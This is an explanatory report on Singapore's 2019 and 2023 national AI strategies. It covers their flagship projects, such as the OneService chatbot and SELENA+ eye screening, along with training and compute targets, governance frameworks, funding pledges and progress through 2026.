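# Singapore's National AI Strategies of 2019 and 2023

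## What did the 2019 strategy promise, and what came of it?

Singapore has published two national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI). Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the first on 13 November 2019. Lawrence Wong, who by then held the same two posts, launched the second, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023. Both are plans rather than laws. In them, the government sets aims, picks areas for public effort and tells companies and universities what support to expect. The 2019 strategy centred on five projects in which public bodies and their partners would build and use AI tools. NAIS 2.0 shifted the focus to the systems that support such projects.

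Singapore is a city-state, so an AI company there has few customers at home and little local data to train on. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong conceded this lack of scale in the foreword to Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but argued that close cooperation among government, industry and researchers could make up for it. But the government had led computerisation since the 1980s, when it began a national programme. By 2019 it was continuing this work through its Smart Nation programme, which was building a digital identity system, spreading electronic payments and moving public services online.

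In May 2017 the government gathered this work into one group under the Prime Minister's Office. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office planned projects, and the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built them. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, a National AI Office opened inside the planning office on 1 October 2019, six weeks before the strategy's launch, to set priorities and bring researchers, companies and agencies together. A report on the launch in Eleven Myanmar described the new office's staff as mainly public officers redeployed from elsewhere.

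### The bet on deployment

The 2019 strategy envisioned that by 2030 Singapore would be "a leader in developing and deploying scalable, impactful AI solutions" in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses. Its emphasis was on deployment. The planners accepted that larger economies would keep their advantages in some fields of AI, and that Singapore would have to choose where to build its own strengths and where to borrow. They also thought that the main obstacle to using AI was often the need to redesign the procedures, computer systems and rules around it, rather than the technology itself, and that a small, well-coordinated state might do this faster than a big one.

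Six days after the strategy's launch, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Smart Nation, promoted Singapore to foreign firms at a conference in Barcelona. He argued that a city-state with a single layer of government can change its regulations quickly, so firms could test products there and then sell them across Southeast Asia, according to *Singapore Sets Sights To Be A Global Hub* (2019) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Huang Jue Jing of the National AI Office made much the same case to students in City Perspectives' *Singapore's national AI strategy*, but admitted that the island lacks the "billions of data points" of bigger countries.

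Singapore continued to support AI research. The government had already committed more than S$500 million to AI research, innovation and enterprise under its five-year research plan, and the planners were proud of the citation impact of the country's AI papers. But they wanted to ground the research in effective deployment too.

The vision is weakest in its use of the word "leader", which the planners did not tie to any ranking, adoption rate or economic measure. Readers can check the 2019 strategy only against its projects and its training and computing targets, which are much more specific.

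### The deployment loop, worked through one chatbot

The planners called their method the "AI deployment loop". Officials identify and define a problem that AI could help with. Engineers then design, prototype and test algorithms for it. An agency puts the tested tool into full service and keeps improving it. What they learn from running it is used in the next round, and the planners expected each round to be shorter than the last.

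The municipal-services chatbot is a good case to follow because its engineers wrote up how they built it. Ten government agencies and 16 town councils shared responsibility for things like cleaning, lighting and footpaths, and residents sent them more than a million pieces of feedback a year. Residents often didn't know who was responsible for fixing a broken light, or they left out details, so an officer had to call them back. The OneService app had existed since 2015, but users had to pick a category from a list and fill in a form.

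For the development stage, GovTech and the Municipal Services Office split the job into predicting the type of complaint, its key details, and the agency that should act. According to GovTech's *Developing the OneService chatbot to improve municipal services* (2021), the type was the easy one to predict because officers had been tagging every app report by type for years. The engineers trained a classifier on two years of reports, more than 160,000 cases, and it picked the right type 80% of the time. Nobody had labelled the details, so municipal staff marked up dates, places and landmarks by hand in 5,600 cases, and the resulting model identified such details with 85% accuracy.

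The system needs more than text to choose the right agency. For example, the town council handles tree pruning in housing estates, while the parks board handles it in parks. The engineers therefore added the resident's location and photographs at this stage, and the system chose correctly 85% of the time. The same data would have improved the first prediction by two or three percentage points, but the engineers left it out of that step because the resident would have had to wait for the answer.

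Next, 450 participants tested the chatbot. The team then reworded some of its messages and retrained the model, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New AI-powered OneService Chatbot for easy reporting of municipal issues* (2021). A trial version opened to the public on WhatsApp and Telegram in July 2021, ahead of the 2022 target. When the model cannot classify a report, the resident can ask for a human agent during office hours. The chatbot, by then called Kaki, became available on Instagram in 2023, according to the Centre for Liveable Cities' *The Municipal Services Office*.

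So the loop was running on schedule, but it is less clear how much it improved the service. The builders reported an 85% success rate at launch, which means that roughly one report in seven would go to the wrong agency. The government later credited Kaki with quicker responses to residents but gave no response times. Reach was also a problem. GovTech's *Kaki-2o*, which proposed a multilingual successor, noted that only 56% of surveyed residents knew about OneService's digital channels.

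### The five projects and their results

The chatbot was the first step of one National AI Project. The planners picked five projects from a list of nine priority sectors because they had social and economic value and could show results quickly. Each had milestones for 2022, 2025 or 2030. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore unveils National AI Strategy* and Eleven Myanmar's launch report both list these milestones.

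| Project | First step, by 2022 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight planning | Common data platform for trucking | AI planning tools at the seaport | The same for air and land cargo |
| Municipal services | Chatbot for residents' reports | Sensors and data to predict faults, such as lift breakdowns | Data-driven planning of estates |
| Chronic disease | Nationwide use of SELENA+, an eye-scan analyser | Heart-risk score from eye scans (no firm year) | New models for high blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol (no firm year) |
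| Personalised education | Automated marking of English assignments | Adaptive learning in mathematics; an AI learning companion | More subjects |
| Border clearance | AI risk assessment of travellers before arrival | Fully automated clearance for all travellers | None |

The best-documented result is in health. SELENA+ is a deep-learning system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. More than 100,000 diabetic patients a year have these photographs taken through a national screening programme, and human graders used to read them all. In *Singapore's artificial intelligence strategy* (Ang and Goh, 2019), the head of the reading centre says the software took over only the first of three levels of checking, which made up most of the routine work. Senior graders still inspect the images it flags.

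In its first phase, SELENA+ processed 38,215 patient cases at six polyclinics (public primary-care clinics). In *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system* (2021), Singapore's Ministry of Health judged it comparable in accuracy to the existing graders. A second phase started at six more polyclinics in December 2020, a year later than Ang and Goh had been led to expect, but the project still met its deadline. In the government's progress report of November 2021, *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported that SELENA+ had been in all 22 polyclinics since July and was projected to screen 120,000 patients a year.

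SELENA+ was comparable to human graders at catching patients who needed a referral, but worse at clearing those who did not. In a pilot with 1,712 consecutive patients, it caught 94.7% of those who needed one and the graders caught 98.9%, a gap small enough to be chance. It correctly cleared 82.2% of the others, while the graders cleared 97.2%, which is a real difference. SELENA+ was better than the graders at finding sight-threatening cases. It raises many false alarms but misses few dangerous cases, so it makes more sense as a first filter backed by people than on its own. The savings are less certain than the accuracy. In 2019 the planners wrote that graders could become up to 70% more productive, while *About SELENA+*, from the national health-technology agency Synapxe, gives a potential cut in workload of up to 50%.

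The planners also hoped that algorithms trained on Singapore's multi-ethnic population would work across Asia. In March 2025, Oman's health ministry adopted SELENA+ for a national screening project, as Nova Hub announced in *THE SULTANATE OF OMAN LAUNCHES NATIONAL DIABETIC SCREENING PROGRAM* (2025).

The rest of the health project has moved more slowly. The planners had promised personal risk scores for chronic disease, starting with a heart-risk model based on the same retinal images, but Synapxe's page still describes that model in the future tense. The nearest thing to a working risk score appears to be a different tool, ACE-AI, which helps family doctors identify patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease. In *BECOMING A HEALTHIER POPULATION* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Health announced plans to deploy it. According to Synapxe's *5 things you didn't know about the development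 of ACE-AI*, eighteen general practitioners tried it for three months in 2024, and national rollout is due from early 2027, more than seven years after the 2019 strategy.

Some parts of the education project arrived early and one arrived late. All of them run on the Student Learning Space, the education ministry's online platform for the national school system, launched in 2018. Adaptive learning, in which software uses a pupil's answers to choose what to teach next, came early. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2021) planned to start with primary and lower-secondary mathematics and hoped to help weaker pupils most. After a two-year pilot in 33 schools, the ministry brought the system to public primary schools nationwide in 2023, as Bangkok Post reported in *Singapore introduces AI in classrooms*. That was two years ahead of the 2025 date, but the coverage was narrow. The ministry's own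 award entry, ITU's *AIEd Initiatives in Singapore Student Learning Space*, mentions only selected topics for Primary 5 and 6, the last two years of primary school.

The automated marking tool for English was due in 2022 but reached the platform in December 2023. It also does less than the 2019 strategy implied. The strategy described a system that could assess essays, but within weeks the ministry told Ang and Goh that the tool would look for errors of grammar, spelling and syntax, while teachers marked ideas, structure and content. The ministry also said it had no plans to use the software in exams. When a member of parliament worried that machine marking might flatten pupils' writing, the ministry's reply in *Automated Marking System* (2021) relied on the same division of labour. By then the ministry was using a more accurate name for the tool, "Learning Feedback Assistant".

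A second tool, launched in the same month, comes closer to marking. Teachers specify what a strong short answer should contain and how to award marks, and the software drafts a comment and suggests a mark, as Apolitical describes in *Student Learning Space*. The Ministry of Education's *AI-enabled Features in SLS* now also lists a "Learning Assistant" for guided learning from Primary 4 upwards, which looks like the learning companion due by 2025 under another name.

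These tools are in use, and Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) confirmed that students have access to adaptive learning, feedback assistants and a speech-evaluation tool. The ministry's accounts give no attainment figures, so they don't show whether students learn more with the tools. The only favourable result on learning comes from an exploratory study at four secondary schools in May 2019, before the strategy existed.

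The freight project differed from the others because the government did not own the data. Hauliers often carry a full container one way and an empty one back. If companies pooled their jobs, software could find a load for the return trip, but the companies had to share information with one another, which Huang, at the National AI Office, called the first step. By November 2021 the port operator PSA and the container depots' trade association had deployed two linked systems, SmartBooking (a single booking platform) and iBOX (which manages depots). The systems exchange data between the main points on a container's route and help companies schedule trucks and staff. That fits the 2022 milestone of a common platform reasonably well, but the progress report has no figures on empty trips, waiting times or congestion, which the project was meant to reduce.

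The 2019 strategy aimed for every traveller, including first-time visitors, to clear immigration automatically, and for Singaporeans to do so without presenting a passport. The first step was to use arrival cards and airline data to sort travellers by risk before they landed, so that officers could concentrate on the few who needed attention. Changi Airport's Terminal 4 was already using facial recognition, with reported savings in manpower and efficiency of up to 20%. In November 2021 the government said that pilots were running in all five of the strategy's projects and were on track. It gave examples of tools in use in health, estates and freight, but no figures for the border. With four years left before the deadline, it was too early to tell whether the border target was realistic.

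The state already ran the services behind the three projects that put tools in front of the public by 2023 (the polyclinics, the school platform and the complaints system), and it held the data. This is roughly what we would expect from the bet on deployment, but it also shows a limit to that bet, since the state doesn't run the services or hold the data in most of the economy.

### The five enablers and their targets

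The planners did not expect five projects to carry the whole strategy. They also named five "enablers", the conditions that AI work in general depends on:

- a "triple helix" partnership of researchers, industry and government
- AI talent and education
- data architecture, meaning rules and systems for sharing good data safely
- a "progressive and trusted environment", covering ethics guidance, regulation and patents
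- international collaboration

Much of what is under these headings already existed in 2019. For example, the ethics guidance was the Model AI Governance Framework, advice for companies that Singapore had published that January. Some of the rest was procedural, such as a plan to let agencies share data with each other within seven working days. Most of the firm numbers concern training people, and AI Singapore, the national AI programme set up in 2017, was responsible for much of that training.

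Its apprenticeship programme has people work full-time on industry projects for nine months. It had trained 60 engineers by the strategy's launch, and the plan was to train up to 500 over the following five years. By November 2021 the total was about 180. If that count includes the first 60, the programme was adding about 60 engineers a year, but it needed to add 100 a year to reach 500.

The strategy aimed to train 25,000 professionals in basic AI coding and implementation by 2025. AI Singapore's course for them had taught just over 5,000 by November 2021, a fifth of the target with a third of the time gone. Literacy courses for adults and schoolchildren were well ahead, having reached more than 55,000 people against a 2025 target of 100,000. Both counts cover three years, so they include some people trained before the strategy began. The pattern is not surprising, since an introductory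 course is far easier to expand than an apprenticeship. The literacy count is the largest, but it is also the weakest measure of Singapore's ability to build AI.

AI Singapore also ran a scheme called 100 Experiments, which shared the cost of AI projects with companies. As of 2019 it had taken on more than 38 projects, ten of which were already in production. One partner, the start-up KroniKare, built a scanner that photographs and assesses chronic wounds at the bedside in under 30 seconds, and a community hospital and a nursing home were using it by the launch. In 2021 Smart Nation Singapore reported that the scheme had supported more than 70 companies, but it did not update the count of projects in production, which would have been more useful for judging a strategy about deployment.

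The last hard target was to raise national computing capacity from 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations per second) to between 15 and 20. The government would spend S$200 million over five years on supercomputers and faster networks. The ASPIRE supercomputers are part of this line of investment. Frontier Enterprise noted at the time that the strategy had no budget of its own beyond this sum. The S$500 million in the launch publicity was research money that the government had already committed.

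### What the government added in 2021

In November 2021 Singapore added finance and government to the original five fields and renamed the National AI Projects "National AI Programmes" to reflect their wider scope. On the same day it announced S$180 million, on top of the earlier S$500 million, for AI research and for partnerships between researchers and industry. This money came under the national research plan and was not a budget for the new programmes.

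The programme in government collected tools that agencies were already developing. The planning authority was working on an AI assistant for urban design. GovTech had JumpStart, which recommends jobs and training to jobseekers and had led to more than 2,000 placements. An early pilot suggested that it could raise total placements on the national jobs portal by 20%. GovTech also offered agencies a shared system for analysing video. The parks board used it to build a public website in three and a half days that showed how crowded each park was, which was useful during the pandemic. This is probably the best example of the shorter cycles that the planners had hoped for, because the parks board could build on an existing system.

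In finance, the aim was to make Singapore a place where banks and insurers develop AI as well as buy it. The programme would build NovA!, a platform to help financial institutions assess companies' environmental impact and spot environmental risks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, was also developing COSMIC, which would let institutions warn one another about customers whose behaviour suggested money laundering. It had finished the first phase of Veritas, a toolkit for checking whether a financial firm's AI models meet its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. For COSMIC, the authority had to get competing companies to share information, as the freight planners did, but it was also those companies' regulator.

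## What did NAIS 2.0 change?

Engineers built each of the 2019 tools for a single job, so the model that reads retinal photographs cannot sort complaints about streetlights. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with no technical training could use a single model to draft letters, summarise documents and write code. *AI in the Public Service* (2025), an ETHOS article written by officials for Singapore's civil servants, says this change prompted the second strategy. AI had become useful almost everywhere, so the government wanted to create the conditions for using it widely, as well as specialised tools in a few sectors.

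Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Building the AI Engineer Nation* that officials consulting people at home on the new strategy discovered by chance that a number of Singaporeans were already working on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. She credited this group with encouraging the government to raise its ambitions, hence the strategy's motto, "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, said the government consulted more than 300 experts and organisations in all.

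The planners gave further reasons in the strategy's introduction, which appears in the OECD's *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025). AI talent and resources were scarce, and a few companies and countries held most of them. Other small countries were moving quickly to attract the same people and investment. The planners admitted that competing might be costly, but thought the benefits would last if the new arrivals became a real part of the local industry. They also worried about safety, because attackers might target AI models and nobody could fully explain how large language models reach their answers, which made it hard to know whether the output was valid or even lawful.

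These reasons support rather different policies, and the planners decided to pursue both. If anyone can use the new models, a small country can teach its people to use them and leave the expensive work of building them to others. But if chips and researchers are scarce, it has to compete for them now.

### Two goals, ten enablers and 15 actions

NAIS 2.0 has two halves, "Excellence" and "Empowerment". Excellence means developing a few areas of AI, or "peaks", where Singapore can advance the field. Empowerment means helping people and businesses to use AI "with confidence, discernment, and trust". The strategy divides the work into three "systems", ten enablers and 15 actions. The work is meant to take three to five years, finishing between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

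Many of the ten enablers came from splitting up the five from 2019. The old partnership of researchers, industry and government became three enablers, and talent and education became two. Compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) now had its own heading, and so did "placemaking", which means giving people who work in AI somewhere to meet. The table condenses AGORA's archived copy of the strategy, *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023).

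| System | Enabler | Action | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry | 1. Attract AI Centres of Excellence | No number; officials will "explore" sector-wide centres |
| | | 2. Strengthen AI start-ups | Direction only |
| | Government | 3. Make the public service more productive | AI training for all officers, no date |
| | Research | 4. Update national research plans | Three research themes, no targets |
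| People and communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI Creators | A dedicated recruitment team, no number |
| | | 6. Increase AI Practitioners | 15,000 people, no date |
| | Capabilities | 7. Get more companies using AI | Direction only |
| | | 8. Train workers sector by sector | Direction only |
| | Placemaking | 9. Open an "iconic" AI site | One site, no date |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute | 10. Increase high-performance compute | "Significantly", no figure |
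| | Data | 11. Build skills in data services and privacy technology | Direction only |
| | | 12. Open government data for the public good | Officials will study a "data concierge" |
| | Trusted environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose | A forum for regulators; officials will "consider" new laws |
| | | 14. Raise the security baseline | Toolkits first, standards later |
| | Leader in thought and action | 15. Be a partner on AI innovation and governance | Training and support for 108 small states, no date |

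Only Action 6 has a numerical target for what Singapore should achieve, and no action has its own deadline. A few others have a yes-or-no test, such as whether the AI site opens, but almost any activity would count as progress on the rest.

In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*, Teo recalled that officials expected parts of the document to be out of date as soon as they published it. The speed of the technology is a good reason not to specify which chips to buy in 2027, but a weaker reason for setting no target for how many companies should be using AI by then.

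### How far the actions support the three shifts

The planners said they were making three shifts from the 2019 strategy. Of these, the 15 actions in the new strategy best support the shift "from projects to systems". None of the actions names a tool to build, whereas the five 2019 projects did. The Tony Blair Institute's *From Strategy to Synergy* (2023) describes a move from trying AI in selected testbeds to deploying it across all sectors. Under this approach, agencies in fields such as health and education would write AI plans for their own sectors. The centre of government would fund promising uses, provide access to compute and help agencies share data with each other.

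Focusing on an ecosystem rather than specific projects makes sense if the main obstacles are common to many projects, as a shortage of engineers or chips would be. But it also makes the strategy harder to judge, because no test of an ecosystem is as simple as checking whether the eye-scan software was in use nationwide by 2022.

The planners used "from opportunity to necessity" to mean that knowing AI was no longer optional. In his launch speech, Wong explained the urgency by saying that research, coding and writing had once seemed safe from automation but no longer were. The 2023 actions reach much further into the workforce than the 2019 projects did. Fong (2023), in *Singapore Unveils Second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0)*, a note for Japan's science and technology agency, links this shift to training more practitioners and getting more companies to adopt AI.

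The planned measures are modest, though. For companies, the government mostly planned to extend schemes it already ran, such as a self-assessment of readiness for AI and a programme that helps small firms go digital. The planners reasoned that most businesses first meet AI inside software they already use, and only look for something more advanced once they have basic digital skills and have seen a benefit. That is plausible, but such gradual persuasion fits oddly with the word "necessity". The officials responsible for each industry would decide what training its workers needed.

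"From local to global" is the most overstated of the three. Smart Nation's 2019 *National AI Strategy* already envisioned Singapore as a "global hub" and listed international collaboration as one of five enablers. The main change was in what Singapore hoped to offer, which in 2019 was mainly a place to test products. By 2023 the planners wanted Singapore to contribute breakthroughs and help write the international rules. Actions 4 and 5 support the research aim through joint grants, shared doctoral training and recruiting top researchers. Under Action 15, the government would start with agreements between pairs of like-minded countries, because these are quicker to reach, and use them as models for wider ones. It would also offer training to the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that Singapore convenes.

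### Companies and Centres of Excellence

Action 1 of NAIS 2.0 aims to get companies to work on AI models and infrastructure as well as applications. Many were already running AI projects, but mostly at the "application layer", meaning that they built products on top of other people's models. An AI Centre of Excellence is a team in Singapore that works on models and infrastructure for its company. Each centre should "own core AI product charters", which appears to mean that the Singapore office is in charge of a product and doesn't just adapt one from headquarters. To attract such teams, the government would offer grants, compute, talent, suitable regulation and introductions to partners.

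Officials would also explore centres that serve a whole sector. A leading company would bring real problems and act as an early customer, while researchers and smaller firms would work on solutions. Wong suggested manufacturing, finance and biomedical science as candidates. Singapore Airlines was keen on one for air transport, as its head of information technology said in EDB's *Singapore updates AI strategy with aim to contribute globally valuable breakthroughs*.

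The weak point of this action is its loose definition of a centre. NAIS 2.0 says the centres' roles "could include" creating new products and intellectual property, but it sets no minimum for staff, spending or output. A company could probably put the name on a team it already had. Counting centres is the obvious way to measure the action, but the count would be a poor guide to how much new work had come to Singapore.

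### Creators, Practitioners and Users

The strategy divides people who work with AI into three groups. Creators are top researchers and engineers who do original work. Practitioners are the data scientists and machine-learning engineers who build and deploy systems. Users are everyone else who works with AI products, along with the firms that employ them. Teo argued for supporting all three groups because a team that designs a good chatbot achieves little if its colleagues aren't comfortable using it.

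Wong said that there would not be many Creators, but that each could have an outsized effect on the people around them. Officials would set up a team to find such people and help them settle in. Action 5 repeats the phrase "from and with Singapore", and the "with" reflects the planners' willingness to consider part-time posts, hybrid arrangements with overseas employers and partnerships with foreign institutions. This is realistic, since a small country is unlikely to persuade many leading researchers to leave San Francisco. However, a part-time professor may add little beyond a famous name. The government tried to guard against this in the visiting professorship that followed in March 2024, which required 20% of the professor's time and a local collaborator, according to Smart Nation's *AI initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024).

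The government also narrowed the research it wanted from these people to three themes: "responsible AI", which covers safety, bias and auditing; "resource-efficient AI", which needs less data, computing and energy; and "reasoning AI", which aims to make models better at handling logical and physical concepts and explaining their answers. Of the three, resource efficiency most obviously suits Singapore, which is short of land and power.

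The target for Practitioners was 15,000. EDB's article gives the starting figure as about 4,500, which fits Wong's promise to "more than triple" the pool. Smart Nation's later factsheet uses "triple", which implies a base of 5,000. Borneo Bulletin's *AI boom Singapore targets 15000 AI practitioners* noted that there was no deadline at the launch. Three months later, the factsheet gave the period as "over 5 years", which puts the deadline at roughly the start of 2029.

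Singapore therefore needed a net increase of at least 10,000 Practitioners, or about 2,000 a year. The AI Apprenticeship Programme, which the planners promised to redesign and expand, had added about 60 engineers a year in its early days. Even at several times that rate, it would supply only a small part of the increase. Most of the new Practitioners would have to come from universities, retraining courses, company placements and immigration.

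Academics quoted by Borneo Bulletin thought the target was achievable. Soo Yuen Jien of the National University of Singapore said its computing school alone has more than 4,000 students at any time, many of them taking courses linked to AI. But his colleague Ben Leong expected most of the new workers to build apps on existing models, and warned that "you can't churn out experts in a hurry". The target of 15,000 is not very ambitious if Practitioners include people who connect a company's website to ChatGPT, but it is hard to meet if they must be able to train and maintain machine-learning systems. The official definitions are closer to the stricter meaning, but the phrase "implement and deploy" could easily cover the looser one.

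It is still a better measure than the 2019 training targets because it counts people available to do the work rather than people who have finished a course. The strategy has no equivalent measure for Users.

### Compute and data

In 2023 the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI work were in short supply worldwide. Singapore also had to contend with the large amounts of power, water and land that data centres use. Wong conceded that the country could not match the major powers in raw computing power and promised only enough for its own research and industry.

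The planners intended to get most of this compute through agreements with chipmakers and cloud companies to bring capacity to Singapore, rather than buy it themselves. They would set aside enough electricity and carbon allowance for the data centres, which they wanted to use renewable energy in the longer term. Industry would get most of the capacity, and the government would manage a small share for research, building local skills and projects that serve the public good.

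This division of labour is sensible because the state controls the scarcest local inputs and private companies can pay for the chips. But the strategy gives no figure for the total or the public share, so readers cannot tell whether the small public share would be enough for a university lab. The 2019 strategy was clearer on this point because it set a numerical target.

The planners thought that data availability had become less of a problem, thanks to open datasets, commercial data markets and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), so they wanted to concentrate on quality and safe sharing. Action 11 therefore supports privacy-enhancing technologies. In federated learning, for example, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own records. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Both could make it easier for competitors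 to pool data, as the freight project required.

Action 12 covers the government's own data, and its most original idea is a proposed "data concierge". A researcher or company would bring the concierge a problem. The concierge would look for suitable government datasets and, if these were closed, negotiate an agreement with the agency that held them. It might even ask an agency to collect new data. For a few valuable uses, it could also act as a trusted go-between for private companies, combining their data and sharing only a product derived from it.

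The concierge would save outsiders from needing to know which agency holds which data, much as the OneService chatbot does for complaints. However, the government promised only to "assess the feasibility" of it. The government would open data selectively for uses that serve the public good, especially those that match national priorities but don't attract commercial funding. Malay Mail (2023) pointed out that the strategy does not specify which data this means. That makes the idea hard to assess, because health records raise very different privacy questions from traffic counts.

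### Regulation, security and the larger risks

Wong argued that governments should not repeat their mistake with social media, which they had largely left unregulated, and "now, everyone is paying the price". But he also opposed strict rules for AI, because nobody can predict how people will use such a general technology. For example, he thought a licence that required developers to prove that their system would cause no harm would stifle innovation.

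He is probably right about that licence, but it is about the strictest rule anyone could propose. A duty to test a system before release, or to report serious accidents, would be much less burdensome, and his argument is weak against either. In ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), officials argued more broadly that laws passed too early may prove ineffective or impossible to enforce, and that existing laws already cover some of the harm. The government can order corrections to false news online whether or not a machine wrote it, and employers are responsible for biased treatment at work even when the bias comes from a model. The companion ETHOS article adds that most AI comes from abroad, so domestic law has limited reach. That makes it harder to control developers, but is less of an obstacle to controlling the banks and hospitals that use AI in Singapore.

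The government offers voluntary guides and tests, along with guidance for particular sectors, instead of a general AI law. The Model AI Governance Framework, its 2019 advice for companies, now has a version for generative AI. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, is software for checking whether a system follows such advice. A company runs standard tests on its model and works through a list of process checks, covering 11 principles such as transparency and reproducibility. The government designed AI Verify for older kinds of AI, so it later added Project Moonshot to test large language models. Regulators also write guidance for their own fields, as the central bank has done for finance and the health ministry for medicine.

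Under Action 13, officials would keep these frameworks up to date and vary the rules according to risk. Software that helps managers choose job candidates needs more care than software that improves a video game. Officials would also try out watermarks for AI-generated content, encourage a local industry of AI testers and create a forum where regulators can share their experience. Action 14 takes a similar approach to security. It begins with advice for companies and individuals, then moves on to technical standards and joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find flaws.

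This approach lets the government change its advice quickly and gives practical help to companies that want to behave well. It does much less to restrain companies that don't, because a firm can ignore the framework and skip the tests without penalty unless an existing law applies.

NAIS 2.0 also describes concerns ranging from the quality of models to "fears around the loss of control and existential risks", and says Singapore "remains open to engaging with all perspectives". Its two priorities "for a start" are making AI systems reliable and preventing people from misusing or attacking them. None of the 15 actions deals specifically with loss of control. The closest is a line in Action 13 about research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on evaluating models.

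This is a little surprising given the launch speech, in which Wong predicted machines with human-level abilities and "independent decision making". He did promise research partnerships, including with the UK's new AI Safety Institute, and in May 2024 Singapore designated a university centre as its own AI safety institute. Teo told Latent Space that she was interested in research on mathematically proving that an AI system is safe. When the interviewer suggested that this might be impossible, she said it "may well be".

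## How has NAIS 2.0 been funded and carried out?

On 16 February 2024, ten weeks after launching NAIS 2.0, Wong used his Budget speech to pledge more than S$1 billion over five years for AI compute, talent and industry development. Two weeks later, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024), which breaks down part of this sum. It lists up to S$500 million for high-performance compute, over S$20 million for scholarships and overseas internships to train students as Practitioners, and S$7 million for a master's programme for Singaporean AI researchers.

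Those sums come to about S$527 million, a little over half of the pledge. The ministry did not say how much would go to industry development, one of the three stated purposes. The S$500 million was a maximum, and the ministry hoped this funding would attract more money from industry.

It is easy to confuse this pledge with two later ones:

| Announced | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
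| Budget 2024 | More than S$1 billion | Five years | Compute, talent and industry development |
| Budget 2025 | S$150 million | Not stated | Enterprise Compute Initiative, which helps companies use AI |
| January 2026 | More than S$1 billion | 2025 to 2030 | Public AI research and research talent |

Under the Enterprise Compute Initiative, companies in Singapore get cloud credits, AI tools and advice from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026, when MDDI published its update to NAIS 2.0, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (the 2026 Update). The National Research Foundation is backing the research money. The 2026 Update divides this money between fundamental research, applied research and talent, but does not give the amount for each.

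The government does not appear to have published how much it has spent from any of these sums. In February 2026, the opposition member of parliament Gerald Giam asked for the projected spending on the government's plans for an AI-empowered economy. MDDI (2026) gave no figure and referred him to the coming Budget. He Ting Ru, also an opposition member, asked that month how the research money would be split, and MDDI (2026) replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities. That is a fair reason not to fix the shares in advance, but it doesn't explain why there is no account of money already spent. The ministry does have some controls over individual grants. MDDI told parliament in another reply that companies must pay part of the cost, and that those building customised AI must reach agreed milestones before they get more money.

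The 2024 pledge works out at about S$200 million a year. AWS plans to invest S$23.5 billion in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029. The comparison is rough, because the government gives no start date for either sum and the AWS figure covers its Singapore operations and cloud infrastructure in general. But the gap is so large that state grants can hardly determine how much compute Singapore has.

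### Companies and research

Over 70 companies have set up AI Centres of Excellence in Singapore, according to the 2026 Update. Their work varies widely. Sea, the company behind the shopping site Shopee, develops its own foundation models for search, advertising and customer service, which is the deeper work the planners wanted. The used-car marketplace Carro has a centre where employees build AI agents to simplify daily operations. This is much closer to the "application layer" that the planners hoped to get beyond.

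The centres that serve a whole sector are easier to assess. One for manufacturing opened in September 2024 and has supported nearly 30 firms. It developed a system with Sunningdale Tech that inspects products for defects, and early trials suggested savings of more than S$150,000 a year per product. It has also built a shared model that predicts when rotating machinery will need maintenance, so that each factory doesn't have to train its own. A second centre, for construction and building management, opened in February 2026. Of the three sectors Wong suggested in 2023, only manufacturing has a centre listed in the 2026 Update.

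The government ran five start-up accelerator programmes with Google, AWS, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. The programmes have supported 165 companies, some of which have revenue. Several leading AI developers have also set up in Singapore. Google DeepMind has a lab there, OpenAI started an applied AI lab in May 2026 and Anthropic opened an office in October (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). It is hard to tell how much of this the strategy caused, since these companies were expanding in many countries.

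The research programme has produced two families of models for Southeast Asia. SEA-LION handles the region's written languages, and MERaLiON handles speech, including local accents and dialects. SEA-LION has more than 60 deployments, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo used it as the base for its own model. Southeast Asian languages are a sensible niche for a small country because the largest developers have concentrated on more widely spoken ones. Action 4 of NAIS 2.0 called for a new national research plan, which was released in January 2026, about two years after the strategy. The plan will fund research centres for resource-efficient and responsible AI, which were both themes in 2023, but it replaces the third 2023 theme, "reasoning AI", with agents, robots and other physical systems.

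### The count of Practitioners

NAIS 2.0 set one numerical target, 15,000 AI Practitioners. In the 2026 Update, the government reports "good momentum" towards it but gives no count. The closest figure is from 2025, when the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which runs much of the government's technology training, put the number of AI professionals at more than 6,000, according to EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025).

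If "AI professionals" means the same as Practitioners, the pool had grown by perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 from the original 4,500 to 5,000. Singapore would then need to add roughly 2,500 a year to reach 15,000 by early 2029, up from the 2,000 a year it needed at the start. The 800 training places announced alongside that count would meet only a small part of that need, especially as AI Singapore's half of them will be spread over three years.

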